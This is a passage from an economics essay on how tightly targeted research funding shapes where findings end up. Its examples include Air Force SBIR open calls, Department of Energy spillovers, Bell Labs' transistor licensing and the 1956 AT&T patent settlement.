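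They found that a 10% increase in government-funded research led companies to increase their own research spending by 5% to 6%. In an industry where the government and companies each spent $100 million, an extra $10 million from the government would lead companies to spend another $5 million to $6 million. Some economists had feared that companies would instead let the government pay for research they would otherwise have funded themselves. The extra private research also raised productivity.

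This is strong evidence that defence research can increase the total amount of research and make industries more productive, but it doesn't show whether the benefits were military or civilian. After learning something from a military project, an aircraft maker might spend its own money on a quieter airliner, or on a better fighter in the hope of winning the next contract. Both would count as private research and could raise the company's productivity. The increase could therefore consist largely of civilian spillovers, or of companies doing more research towards the government's military goals.

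One finding is that when a government spent more on research in an industry, companies in the same industry in other countries also increased their research. Those companies may have learned from the government-funded research, or they may have been trying to keep up with newly subsidised competitors. A defence ministry would also care which countries the companies were in, since it may welcome use by an ally but not by a rival.

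## Does a tighter specification keep results nearer the goal?

A funder that has chosen a goal still has to decide how closely to specify the solution. An air force that wants its pilots to fly safely at night can ask companies for any idea that would help, or it can order a heat-sensing camera of a certain weight and range. Ordering the camera works well only if the air force already knows what the best solution looks like.

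People who argue about targeting often treat choosing a goal and choosing the route to it as one decision. The Mansfield Amendment required a link to a military function but didn't specify what to build, whereas a DARPA programme manager can set both the goal and the route. To isolate the effect of a tight specification, we would want one funder to issue tight and loose calls at the same time, with the same goal and judges. The US Air Force came close to this in 2018.

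### Silver paint or anything useful

Large US agencies must spend a small share of their research budgets on small companies, through the Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR). The Air Force had traditionally used it to issue calls for solutions to very specific problems, such as finding a conductive coating to replace the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In May 2018 it added an open call, in which companies could propose any technology they thought the Air Force might need. It kept issuing the conventional calls, and *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compares the results of the two approaches.

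Howell and colleagues compare winners with applicants who narrowly lost, as Jacob and Lefgren did with NIH fellowships. For both kinds of call, three evaluators independently score each proposal on its technology, team and commercial prospects. The Air Force adds up the scores and funds proposals from the highest total down until the money runs out.

The main analysis covers 2,283 companies that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won an SBIR award. It uses applicants of every rank but gives more weight to those near the cutoff for an award. Before the award, companies just above the cutoff looked much like those just below it, and there was no sign that evaluators had moved favourites above it. Each winner is compared with losers from the same competition, so the open call can't look good merely because it drew stronger applicants.

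These are the estimated effects of winning, in percentage points:

| Outcome after the decision | Average for all applicants | Conventional award | Open award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military contract outside SBIR | 16.6% | −8.6 | +11.4 |
| Venture capital investment | 9.2% | −0.6 | +11.8 |
| Any patent | 11.2% | −8.7 | +8.9 |
| Patent drawing on an unusually wide range of fields | 3.6% | −1.4 | +7.0 |
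| Repeat SBIR awards | 3.1% | +9.3 | −0.7 |

Winning an open award made a company more likely to sell to the military, attract private investors and patent. The only positive effect of winning a conventional award was to make a company more likely to win further SBIR awards, and that effect was borderline significant. The Air Force regards such repeat winning as a failure, because a technology developed under SBIR reaches the armed forces only if somebody later buys it under another contract.

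Open awards did better even though a first open award was worth about $50,000 and lasted three months, compared with $150,000 and nine months for a conventional one.

The estimates are imprecise because so few companies are near each line. The effect of a conventional award on military contracts could plausibly be anywhere from −24 to +7 points. When Howell and colleagues use all 21,365 proposals since 2003, the range narrows to about −4.5 to +0.5 points, so any benefit is probably small. The effect of an open award in this larger sample is about +7 points.

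The looser call produced more military use and more civilian use, so the two don't seem to have competed for the same findings. It resembles the high-output programme in the first section's table of invented examples, but the study counts companies that had any success rather than uses, so it gives no on-target share. The Air Force also wanted both kinds of use. In a 2023 draft, Howell and colleagues report that senior officials confirmed an explicit "dual-use" mandate. Civilian sales were therefore part of the goal, though a funder interested only in weapons would count them as spillovers.

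### Was it the call or the companies?

Applicants to the open call were more likely than conventional applicants to be based near San Francisco, Boston or New York, and more likely to have venture capital already (about 10% did, compared with 2%). Perhaps an award does more for companies like these, in which case the Air Force could have gotten similar results by keeping its specifications and advertising in Silicon Valley.

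Howell and colleagues adjusted for each company's age, size and field of technology, and the results barely changed. For military contracts, the advantage of openness was also clearer among older companies. If openness worked by bringing in start-ups, the advantage should have been largest among young ones.

They then looked at 507 companies that had applied to a conventional call before 2018 and later applied to the open one. Winning an open award raised these companies' chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points, while winning a conventional award had almost no effect on it. This is the best evidence that the type of company doesn't explain the result. The 2023 draft also compares the open call with two other military reforms, which kept specific topics but drew similar companies through faster contracts and visits to start-up hubs. The open call had larger effects than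 either.

The last test compares looser and tighter topics within the conventional programme. Howell and colleagues measured looseness by how much the proposals for a topic differed from one another. Winning raised a firm's chance of a patent by 7.4 percentage points more under the loosest third of topics than under tight ones. For the chance of a military contract, the difference was 6.2 points, but it fell to 4.0 and was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the firm's age, size and technology.

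That weak result matters because it comes from the only test that changes the specification and little else. The open call also changed the task. Its winners could take any route they liked, but they had three months to find an Air Force partner who might buy their idea, and they had to work with that partner to show it was feasible. Some of the extra military contracts may have come from that search rather than from the freedom to choose a topic. A funder that let applicants choose their topic but didn't require them to find a military user might get the patents without the military use.

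### How far the Air Force result reaches

SBIR pays for applied work by small companies, many of which already had something to sell. Howell and colleagues think the open call worked because these companies could offer the Air Force technologies it didn't know existed or hadn't realised it could use. The advantage of openness was larger among companies outside the aerospace and defence industry, which fits this explanation. A physicist with a new theory of magnetism has no comparable technology to offer, so the study is only weak evidence about how tightly to specify basic research.

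The follow-up is also short, at about three years for the last awards, and a new aircraft part can easily take longer than that to enter service. This doesn't seem to explain the conventional calls' weak showing, since conventional awards made between 2003 and 2016 had much longer to produce results and also had no positive effect except on repeat awards. It is more of a problem for the open call, because any contract above $50,000 counts as success, and some of these may have been trials that led nowhere.

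A military contract is a rough measure of use in other ways too. It shows that the military bought something from the company, but not necessarily the technology in the proposal. About half of the later contracts came from services other than the Air Force, so there would be fewer successes if only Air Force contracts counted. Contract records also miss subcontractors, as in Whitehair and Johnson's study. This probably affects conventional topics more, because they often involve improving systems that the big contractors build.

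Myers, Lanahan and Johnson (2025) point out in *Small Business Innovation Applied to National Needs* that comparing winning companies with losing ones can't show whether the country ends up with different inventions or just the same ones from different companies. If an open award helps one drone company take a contract from another that makes much the same drone, the comparison will show more military use even though the military has gained nothing.

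Conventional calls could still keep a larger share of their results near the goal, even if they produce fewer results. The National Academies' *Review of the SBIR and STTR Programs at the Department of Defense* (2026) looks at companies that won second-stage awards from 2012 to 2020, when most military SBIR topics were still conventional. The world's 50 largest arms companies made 49.4% of the later citations to the award winners' patents that credited the programme, but only 11.1% of those to the winners' patents without government funding. Against that baseline, the share for patents crediting the programme is about 4.5 times as high.

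This is one of the few comparisons in military research that has a baseline, but it rests on about 23 patents. Only 8.5% of the 271 patents that credited the programme were cited by a big arms company, and those account for the whole 49.4%. Counting cited patents rather than citations lowers the lift to 2.8 (8.5% compared with 3.0%). Companies may also have used the awards for work that was already the most military. The figures fit the idea that specified research stays fairly close to its goal, but without a matching count for open awards they can't show that the specification kept it there.

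### Narrow energy calls, distant inventions

For its version of SBIR, the Department of Energy publishes about 60 topics a year, and every company must apply under one of them. In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) measured how far the resulting inventions fell from those topics. Whether the topics are narrow depends on what they are compared with. Myers's (2023) lecture slides on the study, in *The Economics of Science*, sum up the department's approach as "please invent", followed by a blank. Howell and colleagues point out that many energy topics cover a whole subsector, such as geothermal power, and are much broader than a request for a substitute for silver paint.

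Myers and Lanahan measured the distance between each topic and the roughly 10,000 classes into which patent examiners sort inventions. They did this by comparing the wording of the topic with the wording of the patents in each class. If a call is for a "giant blue laser", and only patents in one class mention giant blue lasers, that class is close to the call. Classes that share fewer of the call's distinctive words count as medium or far.

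They also had to account for the possibility that the department picks technologies that are about to grow quickly anyway, so they used differences in state funding. Some states automatically add 25% to 100% to any federal SBIR award won by a local company. Six states did so in 2006 and 16 in 2017. Suppose the department spends $1 million on batteries and $1 million on turbines, and the battery companies happen to be in a state that adds 50%. Batteries then get $1.5 million, for reasons unrelated to their promise. If battery patents later grow faster than turbine patents, and the same pattern holds across hundreds of technologies, the extra money is the likely cause. The method would fail if states had introduced the extra funding because a local technology was booming, but the National Academies' *Technical Appendix to Chapter 5* explains that the states mostly wanted to help young companies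 in general.

An extra $1 million led to about 2.9 more patents. The companies that got the grants produced only 0.75 of these, so for each patent of their own, other inventors produced about three. Foreign inventors accounted for 40% of the total. By distance from the call, Myers gives this breakdown:

- close to the call: 1.10 patents (37%)
- medium distance: 1.17 patents (40%)
- far from the call: 0.67 patents (23%)

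If only the close patents count as on target, the on-target share is 37%. This figure is based on the type of technology, while the 39% for NIH research is based on the disease, so the two aren't directly comparable.

An earlier version of the study, described by the National Academies, gives a rough baseline here too. In that version, about 14% of all classes were close to at least one of the department's topics. If the extra patents had been spread evenly across all classes, at most 14% would have landed close to the call that funded them, which gives a lift of at least 2.6. But patents cluster in busy fields such as computing, and the model ignores classes beyond a certain distance, so the true lift could be lower.

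The cost per patent also depends on what the funder wants. The department spent about $340,000 per extra patent if all of them are counted, but about $908,000 if only those close to its calls are counted. An agency that needs a particular device should expect to pay the higher figure. The lower figure is relevant only if the agency also values inventions outside the areas it called for.

A result can be far from the original call and still serve the funder's goal. Subsurface Insights, a company in New Hampshire, got its first funding to monitor contaminated ground and now supplies companies that store heat in underground water. An energy department would be unlikely to consider that change a failure.

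Only about half of these spillovers would have shown up in citations. Myers and Lanahan found the rest by counting all patents in a class, including those that did not cite a grant recipient's work. Studies that rely on direct citations, like the one of defence-funded papers in the last section, may therefore miss many spillovers. They probably miss more of the distant uses, because people in other fields are less likely to have read the original work, so the on-target shares they report may be too high.

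Most of the inventions in the study fell outside the closest classes, even though every company had applied under a set topic. The study doesn't show what the department's specifications achieved, because the department had no open call to compare them with. At the NIH, papers from RFA grants strayed slightly more than papers from ordinary grants.

### When the funder knows what it needs

Specifications remain useful when the funder knows exactly what is missing. Myers and colleagues argue that small companies are especially good at risky, small-scale problems that an agency can define in advance. Picometrix, for instance, developed a tool to inspect the seams between the F-35 fighter's panels. An open call might never have produced it, because few outsiders would have known the seams were a problem.

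The Pentagon now has to use both methods. Since 2022 Congress has required each part of the department with an SBIR programme to hold at least one open call a year. After Congress renewed the programme in 2026, the department issued more than 90 topics and promised to align its spending with "our most urgent warfighting needs", according to Executive Gov, a trade news site. That promise concerns the goal, so a topic can meet it and still let companies choose the solution.

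Even an exact specification does little to limit how a finding is later used. Motiv Space Systems, a small company, built the mechanical arm NASA needed for its Perseverance rover to collect rock samples on Mars. Motiv has since applied the same technology to bomb disposal and to oil and gas extraction.

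## What does Bell Labs show about who gets to use a finding?

A funder can also try to control who uses a finding after the research is over. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, was well placed to do this because it paid for research in its own laboratory and owned the resulting patents. A dispute with the government then pushed it into sharing them, first for a fee and later for free. Much of the research was long finished by then, so the goal behind it can't explain any change in how outsiders used it.

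### Why a telephone company paid for physics

AT&T owned Bell Labs jointly with Western Electric, its equipment-making subsidiary. Nelson (1962), in *The Link Between Science and Invention*, puts Bell Labs' staff at about 11,000, a third of them scientists and engineers. About 85% of these professionals developed equipment for the telephone system or the armed forces. The other 15%, around 500 people, did research, much of it not aimed at a particular product.

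Nelson attributes this to the size and variety of the company's business. Nobody can predict what basic research will turn up, so a company with only a few products probably can't use the results, while one that makes everything from cables to exchanges can be fairly confident of using some of them. According to *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017), AT&T also had little to gain from spending less on research, because regulators limited the return it could earn.

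James Fisk, the president of Bell Labs, said there was "no difference between good science and good science relevant to our business". Managers therefore let scientists choose their own projects, but they also chose which scientists to hire. Nelson shows that hiring shaped the research, since Bell Labs had no geneticists and few organic chemists. Researchers worked in the same building as the engineers who developed telephone equipment, so the researchers heard about practical problems over lunch as well as in seminars. A scientist could pursue an unrelated subject for a while, but if nothing useful came of it, managers eventually asked them to return to work related to the business or leave. They even asked Karl Jansky, who had discovered radio waves coming from the Milky Way, to change his line of research.

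Bell Labs did target its research, but it chose fields and people rather than projects. This may also have been cheap. Myers found that the NIH would have to offer scientists far more money to get them to move even modestly away from their usual topics. Bell Labs mostly avoided that cost by hiring people who were already interested in the fields it had chosen.

In 1945, Bell Labs expanded its work on one of those subjects, solid-state physics, which is the study of how solid materials behave. The physicist William Shockley persuaded managers to put the laboratory's physicists, chemists and metallurgists in this field into one group. Part of the group would study *semiconductors*, materials such as germanium and silicon that conduct electricity less well than metals. Physicists had a promising theory of how semiconductors worked, and metallurgists had learned to make very pure crystals during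 wartime radar research. Better semiconductor devices would clearly be useful in telephone equipment. Shockley also hoped to make an amplifier out of a solid crystal to replace the vacuum tube, which was bulky, used a lot of power and often burned out.

### How much of the transistor did anyone plan?

The solid-state group cost about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists, and probably fewer than half of them worked on semiconductors. In its early reports, the group described its purpose as advancing knowledge about semiconductors and didn't mention amplifiers. Several members had little interest in practical uses. Shockley was interested in them and drew much of the group's work towards an amplifier, though Nelson could not tell how much of this was due to his authority and how much to his infectious enthusiasm.

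Shockley planned to control the current through a semiconductor by applying an electric field, which should change the number of electrons free to move inside it. According to the calculations, this would amplify a signal. In experiments in 1946 and 1947, the effect was about a thousandth of the predicted size and sometimes in the wrong direction.

John Bardeen, a theorist in the group, suggested that the field was acting on electrons trapped at the surface. Bardeen and Walter Brattain ran experiments to test this idea and find a way round the problem. In one, they placed two metal contacts close together on a germanium crystal and found that connecting a battery to one contact increased the current through the other. They had not expected this experiment to produce an amplifier, but it did, and the amplifier worked on a different principle from Shockley's design.

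Explaining how the accidental amplifier worked led to a better one. Both electrons and "holes" carry current in a semiconductor. Holes are gaps where electrons are missing, and they behave like positive charges. One kind of carrier usually far outnumbers the other, and physicists had been ignoring the rarer kind, which the amplifier depended on. Once Shockley saw this, he could design the junction transistor on paper, and Bell Labs had a reliable one by 1951.

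The transistor is therefore mixed evidence on whether aiming research at a goal works. Shockley, at least, wanted an amplifier, and the group made one, but no manager could have planned the steps in advance. Nelson thinks the goal mattered at the end, because a physicist who had worked out the same theory with no interest in amplifiers might not have seen that it described one. This seems plausible, but it rests on one success. A group at Purdue University was doing work that might also have led to the transistor, so Bell's interest in amplifiers may have affected when the transistor appeared and who owned it more than whether it appeared.

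The transistor's uses were much less predictable than the device itself, and the main ones were in products other than telephones. By 1962, Nelson reports, it had made its greatest difference in products that had been uneconomical without it, above all compact computers, but also hearing aids, portable radios, satellites and the navigation and bombing systems of military aircraft.

### What AT&T sold for $25,000

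In 1949 the US government sued to separate AT&T from Western Electric, accusing them of monopolising the market for telephone equipment. AT&T's managers didn't want to draw attention to the company's power by charging high prices for the transistor or keeping it to themselves. Some of their engineers also wanted to share it. Jack Morton, who led its development, expected other companies to improve the transistor and thought Bell could learn from them.

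*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) describes how AT&T shared and licensed transistor technology. In September 1951 Bell Labs explained the technology to military officials and to engineers working on military equipment. In April 1952 it held a nine-day course for more than 100 people from almost 40 companies, including a visit to Western Electric's transistor factory. About 30 companies then licensed the patents, each paying $25,000 in advance against future royalties. AT&T charged no royalties on hearing aids, in honour of Alexander Graham Bell's work with deaf people.

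One company, Centralab, sent Jack Kilby, an engineer who later co-invented the integrated circuit, the forerunner of the computer chip. Masaru Ibuka got a licence for Sony, then a small company struggling to survive, and its pocket radio sold more than 1.5 million units. Texas Instruments hired Gordon Teal, who had worked on the crystals at Bell Labs, and made the first American pocket transistor radio.

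Nagler and colleagues took 72 patents by the Bell scientists who worked on the transistor. They compared each one with patents from other companies that were published in the same year, belonged to the same technology class and had the same number of citations before 1952. Before the 1952 course, citations from other companies followed much the same path for both groups. Afterward, citations to the transistor patents jumped, and averaged about 135% more than those to the comparison patents.

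They also looked at the Bell patents that had nothing to do with transistors, which became free to use in 1956. These are the increases implied by their estimates, relative to the comparison patents:

| Citations from other companies | Transistor patents, licensed in 1952 | Other Bell patents, free from 1956 |
|---|---|---|
| All | +136% | +17% |
| In the same technology class | +156% | +30% |
| In a different technology class | +117% | +5% (not statistically significant) |

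Opening up the transistor led to many more inventions in distant fields, while opening up an ordinary patent mostly helped people working on similar technology. The table that splits by technology class doesn't show whether the new inventions served AT&T's goal, because a better transistor for a radio would fall in the same class as one for a telephone exchange. When Nagler and colleagues sorted the citing patents by industry, they found no increase among those most likely to be used in telephone equipment.

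The 135% figure is hard to trust. Nothing in the comparison group was as important as the transistor, although the group included a patent on television. Interest in transistors might also have grown sharply in 1952 without the licences, because Bell Labs had only just shown that the junction transistor worked. An earlier estimate by Watzinger and colleagues, which used a broader definition of a transistor patent, was only 52%.

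Comparing other companies with IBM, RCA and General Electric deals with some of this. Those three already had agreements that let them use Bell's patents, so the 1952 licences changed little for them. If citations had jumped only because engineers realised that the transistor was ready, theirs should have risen about as much as everyone else's. They did rise, but by much less. Access therefore probably caused a large part of the jump, though Nagler and colleagues say they can't tell whether it led to more inventions in the end or only made the same ones happen sooner.

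AT&T had sold training along with licences, and both seem to have helped. Companies that attended the courses increased their citations to the transistor patents far more, relative to what would be expected, than companies that did not. But few companies attended, and those that did were probably the most interested. About 60% of the total increase came from companies that had neither attended nor bought one of the first licences. Some of these companies may have bought licences later, as Sony did. They could also read the course notes, which Bell Labs published and engineers nicknamed "Ma Bell's cookbook". The price mattered less, since citations did not rise any further when the patents became free in 1956.

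### The settlement of 1956

The lawsuit ended in January 1956 without a break-up, after the Defense Department had lobbied to keep Bell Labs and its parent together. AT&T agreed to stay out of every business except telecommunications and to let almost anyone use its existing patents without paying. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. About 58% of them were most likely to be useful outside the telephone industry, because of Bell's basic research and its war work.

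In the 2020 journal version of their study, Watzinger and colleagues find that the settlement led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The 2017 working paper version follows 4,533 Bell patents published before the lawsuit began, so AT&T could not have chosen what to patent with the settlement in mind. It matches them to 70,180 patents owned by others, using the same method as the transistor study.

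Until 1954 the two groups received citations at the same rate. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more than they would have without the settlement, or about 13.5 citations a year for every 100 patents instead of 11.5. The working paper dates the start of the increase to 1955, when companies could already have heard what AT&T was offering the government. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), a summary of the published article, dates it to 1956. The gap closed around 1960 or 1961, when many of the patents expired. This fits the idea that access caused the increase, because anyone can use an expired patent for free, whoever owned it.

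The free licences excluded General Electric, RCA and Westinghouse because they already had agreements with AT&T. A fourth company, ITT, shared patents with AT&T. None of these four companies began to cite Bell's patents more, though a boom in Bell's fields would probably have led them to do so.

Some of the 17% increase in citations could come from companies citing Bell patents more openly, not from new inventions. A company that uses someone else's invention without permission has a reason not to mention it, and after 1956 that reason was gone. Watzinger and colleagues also counted all patents in narrow fields, whatever they cited, so a change in citing habits couldn't affect the result. They found about 25% more patents in fields where Bell patents had become free than in similar fields without them. But the increase began in 1953, before the settlement, so the licences of 1952 or growth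 in the fields Bell favoured probably account for some of it.

### Young companies, and no new telephones

Young and small companies and individual inventors accounted for about 70% of the extra citations. They cited Bell's patents 32% more than expected, compared with 6% for everyone else. Before the settlement, AT&T had preferred to trade its patents for the use of other companies' patents. A large electronics company had plenty to trade, but a start-up might have had nothing AT&T wanted.

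The settlement made almost no difference in telephone equipment. AT&T's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. An inventor could now use Bell's patents to build a better telephone but had almost nobody to sell it to. A witness told Congress that permission to manufacture was rather useless without a market.

So free access moved the uses of Bell's research away from the company's own goal. Suppose that outsiders had been using it 100 times a year, 40 of them in telephones. If the total rises by 17% and all the extra uses are elsewhere, the share in telephones falls from 40% to about 34%. Nobody has redirected any research, and telephone users have lost nothing. (The figure of 40 is invented, and citations from other companies leave out whatever Bell did with its own inventions.)

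The settlement also shifted AT&T's research toward telecommunications, which accounted for a larger share of its new patents once it could not enter other industries. That shift can't explain the 17% increase, which comes from patents Bell already had. Bell built on its own earlier patents slightly less than before, but the drop was less than a third of the increase among other companies, so outsiders did more than replace Bell's own follow-on work.

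### When private money replaces public money

Bell's patents became easier for outsiders to use. In *Cutting the Innovation Engine*, Babina, He and colleagues (2023) studied what happens to university research when federal funding falls and companies pay for more of it, a change that probably had the opposite effect.

Babina and colleagues used records of everyone paid from each research grant at 22 American universities from 2001 to 2017. They looked for federal programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in one year and later recovered. A temporary drop like this is more likely to come from a budget fight in Congress than from a lack of new ideas in the field. They compared about 1,300 researchers who depended mainly on a programme with such a cut to 16,700 who didn't.

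After a cut, the affected researchers' total funding fell by 14%. In fields that received any private money, private funding rose by 29%, which made up for part of the loss. The researchers published about 15% fewer papers, and their chance of starting a high-tech company fell by about 80%. But their chance of being named on a patent roughly doubled. The extra patents were more likely to belong to private companies, and other inventors cited them less and used them in a narrower range of fields.

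Contracts probably explain much of this. Federal grants usually let researchers publish their results or take them to a start-up, while companies that sponsor university research generally get broad rights to the results. Of the university researchers' patents that belonged to private companies, more than 40% belonged to the company that had funded the research. Pairing owners and funders at random would have given 1.6%. With 40% as the on-target share and 1.6% as the baseline, the lift is at least 25, far higher than any estimate for research goals so far.

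The comparison is a little unfair, because a company can secure ownership of a finding by contract, but no contract can guarantee a result such as a cure for cancer. Companies also don't use every patent they own. In 1934 a government investigation found that AT&T owned or controlled 9,255 patents and was using only 4,225 of them. The researchers had less money as well as different funders, so Babina and colleagues can't fully separate the two effects. Less money alone would explain fewer papers, but it is unlikely to explain twice as many patents.

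Patents and start-ups were both rare, at about two for every 1,000 researchers a year, so the large percentages describe small numbers of events. The publication results cover only biomedical journals. Still, the study gives good reason to think that funders influence more than the choice of topic. Even for the same experiment, the choice of funder could change who controls the result.

### Does this need a monopoly?

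AT&T was so unusual that its patents might be a poor guide to other companies' patents. Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman studied patents challenged in an American appeals court that assigns judges at random, so luck helps decide which patents survive. When the court struck a patent down, later patents cited it about 50% more on average, according to their abstract, reprinted in Club Troppo's *How patents block innovation* (2014). The effect varied a lot between patents. Watzinger and colleagues add that the increase came mainly from small companies building on large companies' patents, as it did with Bell.

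People rarely go to court over a worthless patent, so 50% is probably too high for a typical one. Watzinger and colleagues cite studies of biotechnology and chemistry that found increases of 10% to 20%, and a study of patents on human genes that found none. So an owner can hinder others' use of a finding without being a monopolist, but not every owner does. If owners already license to anyone who asks, or never enforce their rights, a funder that insists on open access will change very little.

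The lack of new telephone inventions, by contrast, probably did depend on the monopoly. If dozens of companies had been selling telephones in 1956, some would surely have used Bell's patents to improve their phones. Free access might then have increased uses both inside and outside the industry, and the share serving the original goal could have stayed the same or even risen. A funder that opens up its findings should therefore look at who is able to sell or use the resulting products, since they need more than permission to do so.

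### Would closing the door redirect anyone?

If opening access adds uses far from the goal, restricting it should remove them. But the evidence gives little reason to think that people shut out of one use would switch to the one the funder wants. Nagler and colleagues found no sign that inventors abandoned similar technologies to work on the transistor patents when these became available, so the new uses seem to have been mostly additional. Most of this evidence comes from opening access, but if the same holds in reverse, a company that can't get a licence for a transistor radio will make some other radio, or none, rather than start designing telephone exchanges.

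Restricting how findings are used could still raise the on-target share. Suppose a programme's findings have 40 uses that serve its goal and 60 that don't. If the owner licenses them only for the intended purpose, and this stops half of the other uses, the on-target share rises from 40% to 57% (40 out of 70). The goal is served no better than before, so only a funder that fears harm from the other uses, as some funders of AI research do, would benefit.

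Babina and colleagues come closest here to testing tighter access, and their results suggest some of each effect. More of the patents went to the companies that paid for the research, which is a kind of redirection. But there were also fewer papers and start-ups, and the patents were less useful to other inventors.

Patents also cover only part of what people learn from research. Shockley spent most of 1949 writing a book on the theory behind the junction transistor, and anyone could read it. Shockley and Teal left Bell Labs in the 1950s and took what they knew with them. A group at Purdue was working along similar lines, so AT&T might have gained only a few years by refusing to license its patents.

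Those years could have been expensive for AT&T itself. Morton wanted other companies to have the transistor because they would make it cheaper and more reliable, and Bell could then use the improvements. The engineers who worked out how to mass-produce transistors for pocket radios may have helped the telephone network a good deal, even though the radios themselves did nothing for it.

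## Why do some findings stay near their goal while others travel?

When AT&T opened its patents in the 1950s, the transistor led to many more inventions in distant fields, while ordinary patents mostly helped people working on similar technology. Access can't explain that difference, because the ordinary patents were free, while companies had to pay for transistor licences. The nature of the finding and the people who might use it must also matter.

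### Surprising discoveries that stay on target

A discovery can be surprising without travelling beyond its original goal. *Serendipity* (Yaqub, 2018) sorts lucky discoveries by what the researchers were looking for and which problem they ended up solving. Many of the examples come from the papers of the sociologist Robert Merton, who collected such stories for decades.

| Type | Looking for | Found | Example |
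|---|---|---|---|
| Mertonian | The answer to a set problem | That answer, by an unexpected route | Charles Goodyear spent ten years trying to make rubber withstand heat, then accidentally let rubber and sulphur touch a hot stove |
| Walpolian | The answer to a set problem | The answer to a different problem | Investigators checking whether an enemy had gassed some soldiers saw that mustard gas lowered white blood cell counts, which suggested a cancer treatment |
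| Bushian | Nothing in particular | The answer to an existing problem | Wilhelm Röntgen was repeating another scientist's experiments when he noticed the glow that revealed X-rays |
| Stephanian | Nothing in particular | The answer to a problem that came up later | Édouard Bénédictus dropped a flask that cracked but held together, and later heard about injuries from car windscreens |

If a funder has set a goal, only Walpolian discoveries are spillovers, because they solve a different problem from the one targeted. Mertonian discoveries reach the intended goal by an unexpected route. The transistor was Mertonian, at least for Shockley, who wanted an amplifier and whose group made one by accident. The leukaemia drug that became a treatment for HIV was Walpolian. Mertonian stories show only that managers can't plan the route to a goal, though defenders of untargeted research often cite them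 alongside Walpolian ones. Yaqub adds that the usual argument for basic research gets weaker if luck turns out to be just as common in targeted research as in untargeted research.

The boundaries between the types depend on when the story starts and stops. Someone who looked only at the moment Goodyear's mixture touched the stove might think he had no problem in mind. Roy Plunkett was looking for a refrigerant when he found Teflon, which was too expensive for any use until the builders of the atomic bomb needed gaskets. Yaqub also required only that the stories be plausible, and Merton had been unable to confirm many of his own. Since the stories are all successes, they can't show how common each type is.

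Even a good count would not settle how to spend money. Knowing that unexpected benefits are likely is hardly a guide to dividing a budget between fields, according to an essay published by BBVA OpenMind. A funder would need some idea of which findings are likely to travel.

### Laws, facts and instruments

Richard Nelson, the economist who wrote the history of the transistor, argued in 1959 that successful basic research often has practical value in many fields. One example is the phase rule, which the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs worked out in the 1870s. It relates the number of substances in a mixture to the number of forms, such as solid, liquid and gas, that can exist together in balance. The rule applies whatever the substances are, so engineers have used it both to refine petroleum and to separate metal ores.

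Research with a narrow aim can produce general findings. Sadi Carnot was trying to make steam engines more efficient when he helped to found thermodynamics. In *Reflections on "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research"*, Nelson (2006) says that in 1959 he still half believed that basic researchers took little interest in applications, and that studying the transistor changed his mind. He now thinks that most modern science, including university science, belongs to fields defined by a practical use, such as cancer research, materials science and computer science. In two surveys, industrial research managers mostly named such fields as the most useful to them.

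Some inventions keep spreading long after they first appear. In 1995, Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg offered an explanation with their theory of *general-purpose technologies*, which many industries can use, which keep improving, and which prompt further inventions in the industries that adopt them. The electric motor is one of their examples. Each new use, from factory machines to washing machines, gave manufacturers another reason to improve motors, and better motors suited still more uses. Through this feedback, a technology that starts with slightly more uses than others can end up with far more.

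Most findings are much more local. They are facts about one thing, and they help mainly with similar things. Carnehl and Schneider (2022), in *A Quest for Knowledge*, describe this with a model in which similar questions sit close together on a line and the answers drift randomly from one question to the next. If scientists know one answer, their uncertainty about another (measured as its variance) grows in proportion to the distance between the two. For a question that lies between two known answers, at distances a and b from them:

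uncertainty = (a × b) ÷ (a + b)

Suppose scientists know the answer at point 0 and want the answer at point 4, where their uncertainty is 4. Finding the answer at point 8 halves that uncertainty, to (4 × 4) ÷ 8 = 2. At point 100, the same discovery reduces uncertainty only from 100 to 92.

Carnehl and Schneider use the shapes of proteins as an example. Proteins with similar chemical sequences usually fold into similar shapes, so measuring one protein's shape helps biologists guess the shapes of related proteins but helps little with unrelated ones. Enough of these local findings can still be combined into something more general. Biologists have put more than 150,000 measured shapes into a public database, which Google DeepMind used to train AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins nobody has measured.

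Instruments and methods often travel further than the facts they were built to find. In *Scientific instrumentation and university research*, Rosenberg (1992) traces how instruments move from one discipline to another, from university laboratories into industry, and from industry back into research. Medicine has gained a great deal from instruments developed in other fields, especially physics.

Magnetic resonance shows why. In 1946 two groups of physicists detected how atomic nuclei in a magnetic field respond to radio waves. They wanted to study the nuclei, and few people outside physics cared about the exact strength of a hydrogen nucleus's magnetism. But the technique worked on almost anything that contained hydrogen. Chemists used it to identify molecules, and in the 1970s other researchers adapted it to make pictures of the inside of the body. Doctors who order an MRI scan don't need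 to know what the physicists found, or even what they were trying to find out. The search for cancer viruses also produced equipment and techniques that were useful for other work.

### What French research budgets imply

The reach of basic research is hard to measure because nobody can follow every finding. In *Back to Basics*, Akcigit, Hanley and Serrano-Velarde (2019) infer it from what companies choose to spend.

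Akcigit and colleagues start from the idea, which Nelson also applied to Bell Labs, that a company with "fingers in many pies" can use more of what basic research turns up. The chemical company Du Pont let Wallace Carothers study very long molecules with no product in mind because it expected to find a use for almost any breakthrough in chemistry. His work led to nylon. Akcigit and colleagues note that nylon was used in textiles, cars and military hardware, and that Du Pont did business in all three.

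If the results of basic research often spread beyond the industry they were meant for, companies that work in many industries should do relatively more of it. Otherwise, the number of industries a company works in should make little difference. Akcigit and colleagues tested this with a French government survey that asks companies to report basic and applied research separately. They used 13,708 yearly company records from 2000 to 2006 and divided the economy into ten broad industries.

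Companies that operated in more industries spent relatively more on basic research, even after adjusting for size. Akcigit and colleagues estimate that each additional industry was associated with a rise of about three percentage points in the ratio of basic to applied spending. That is half as much again as the average for a company in a single industry.

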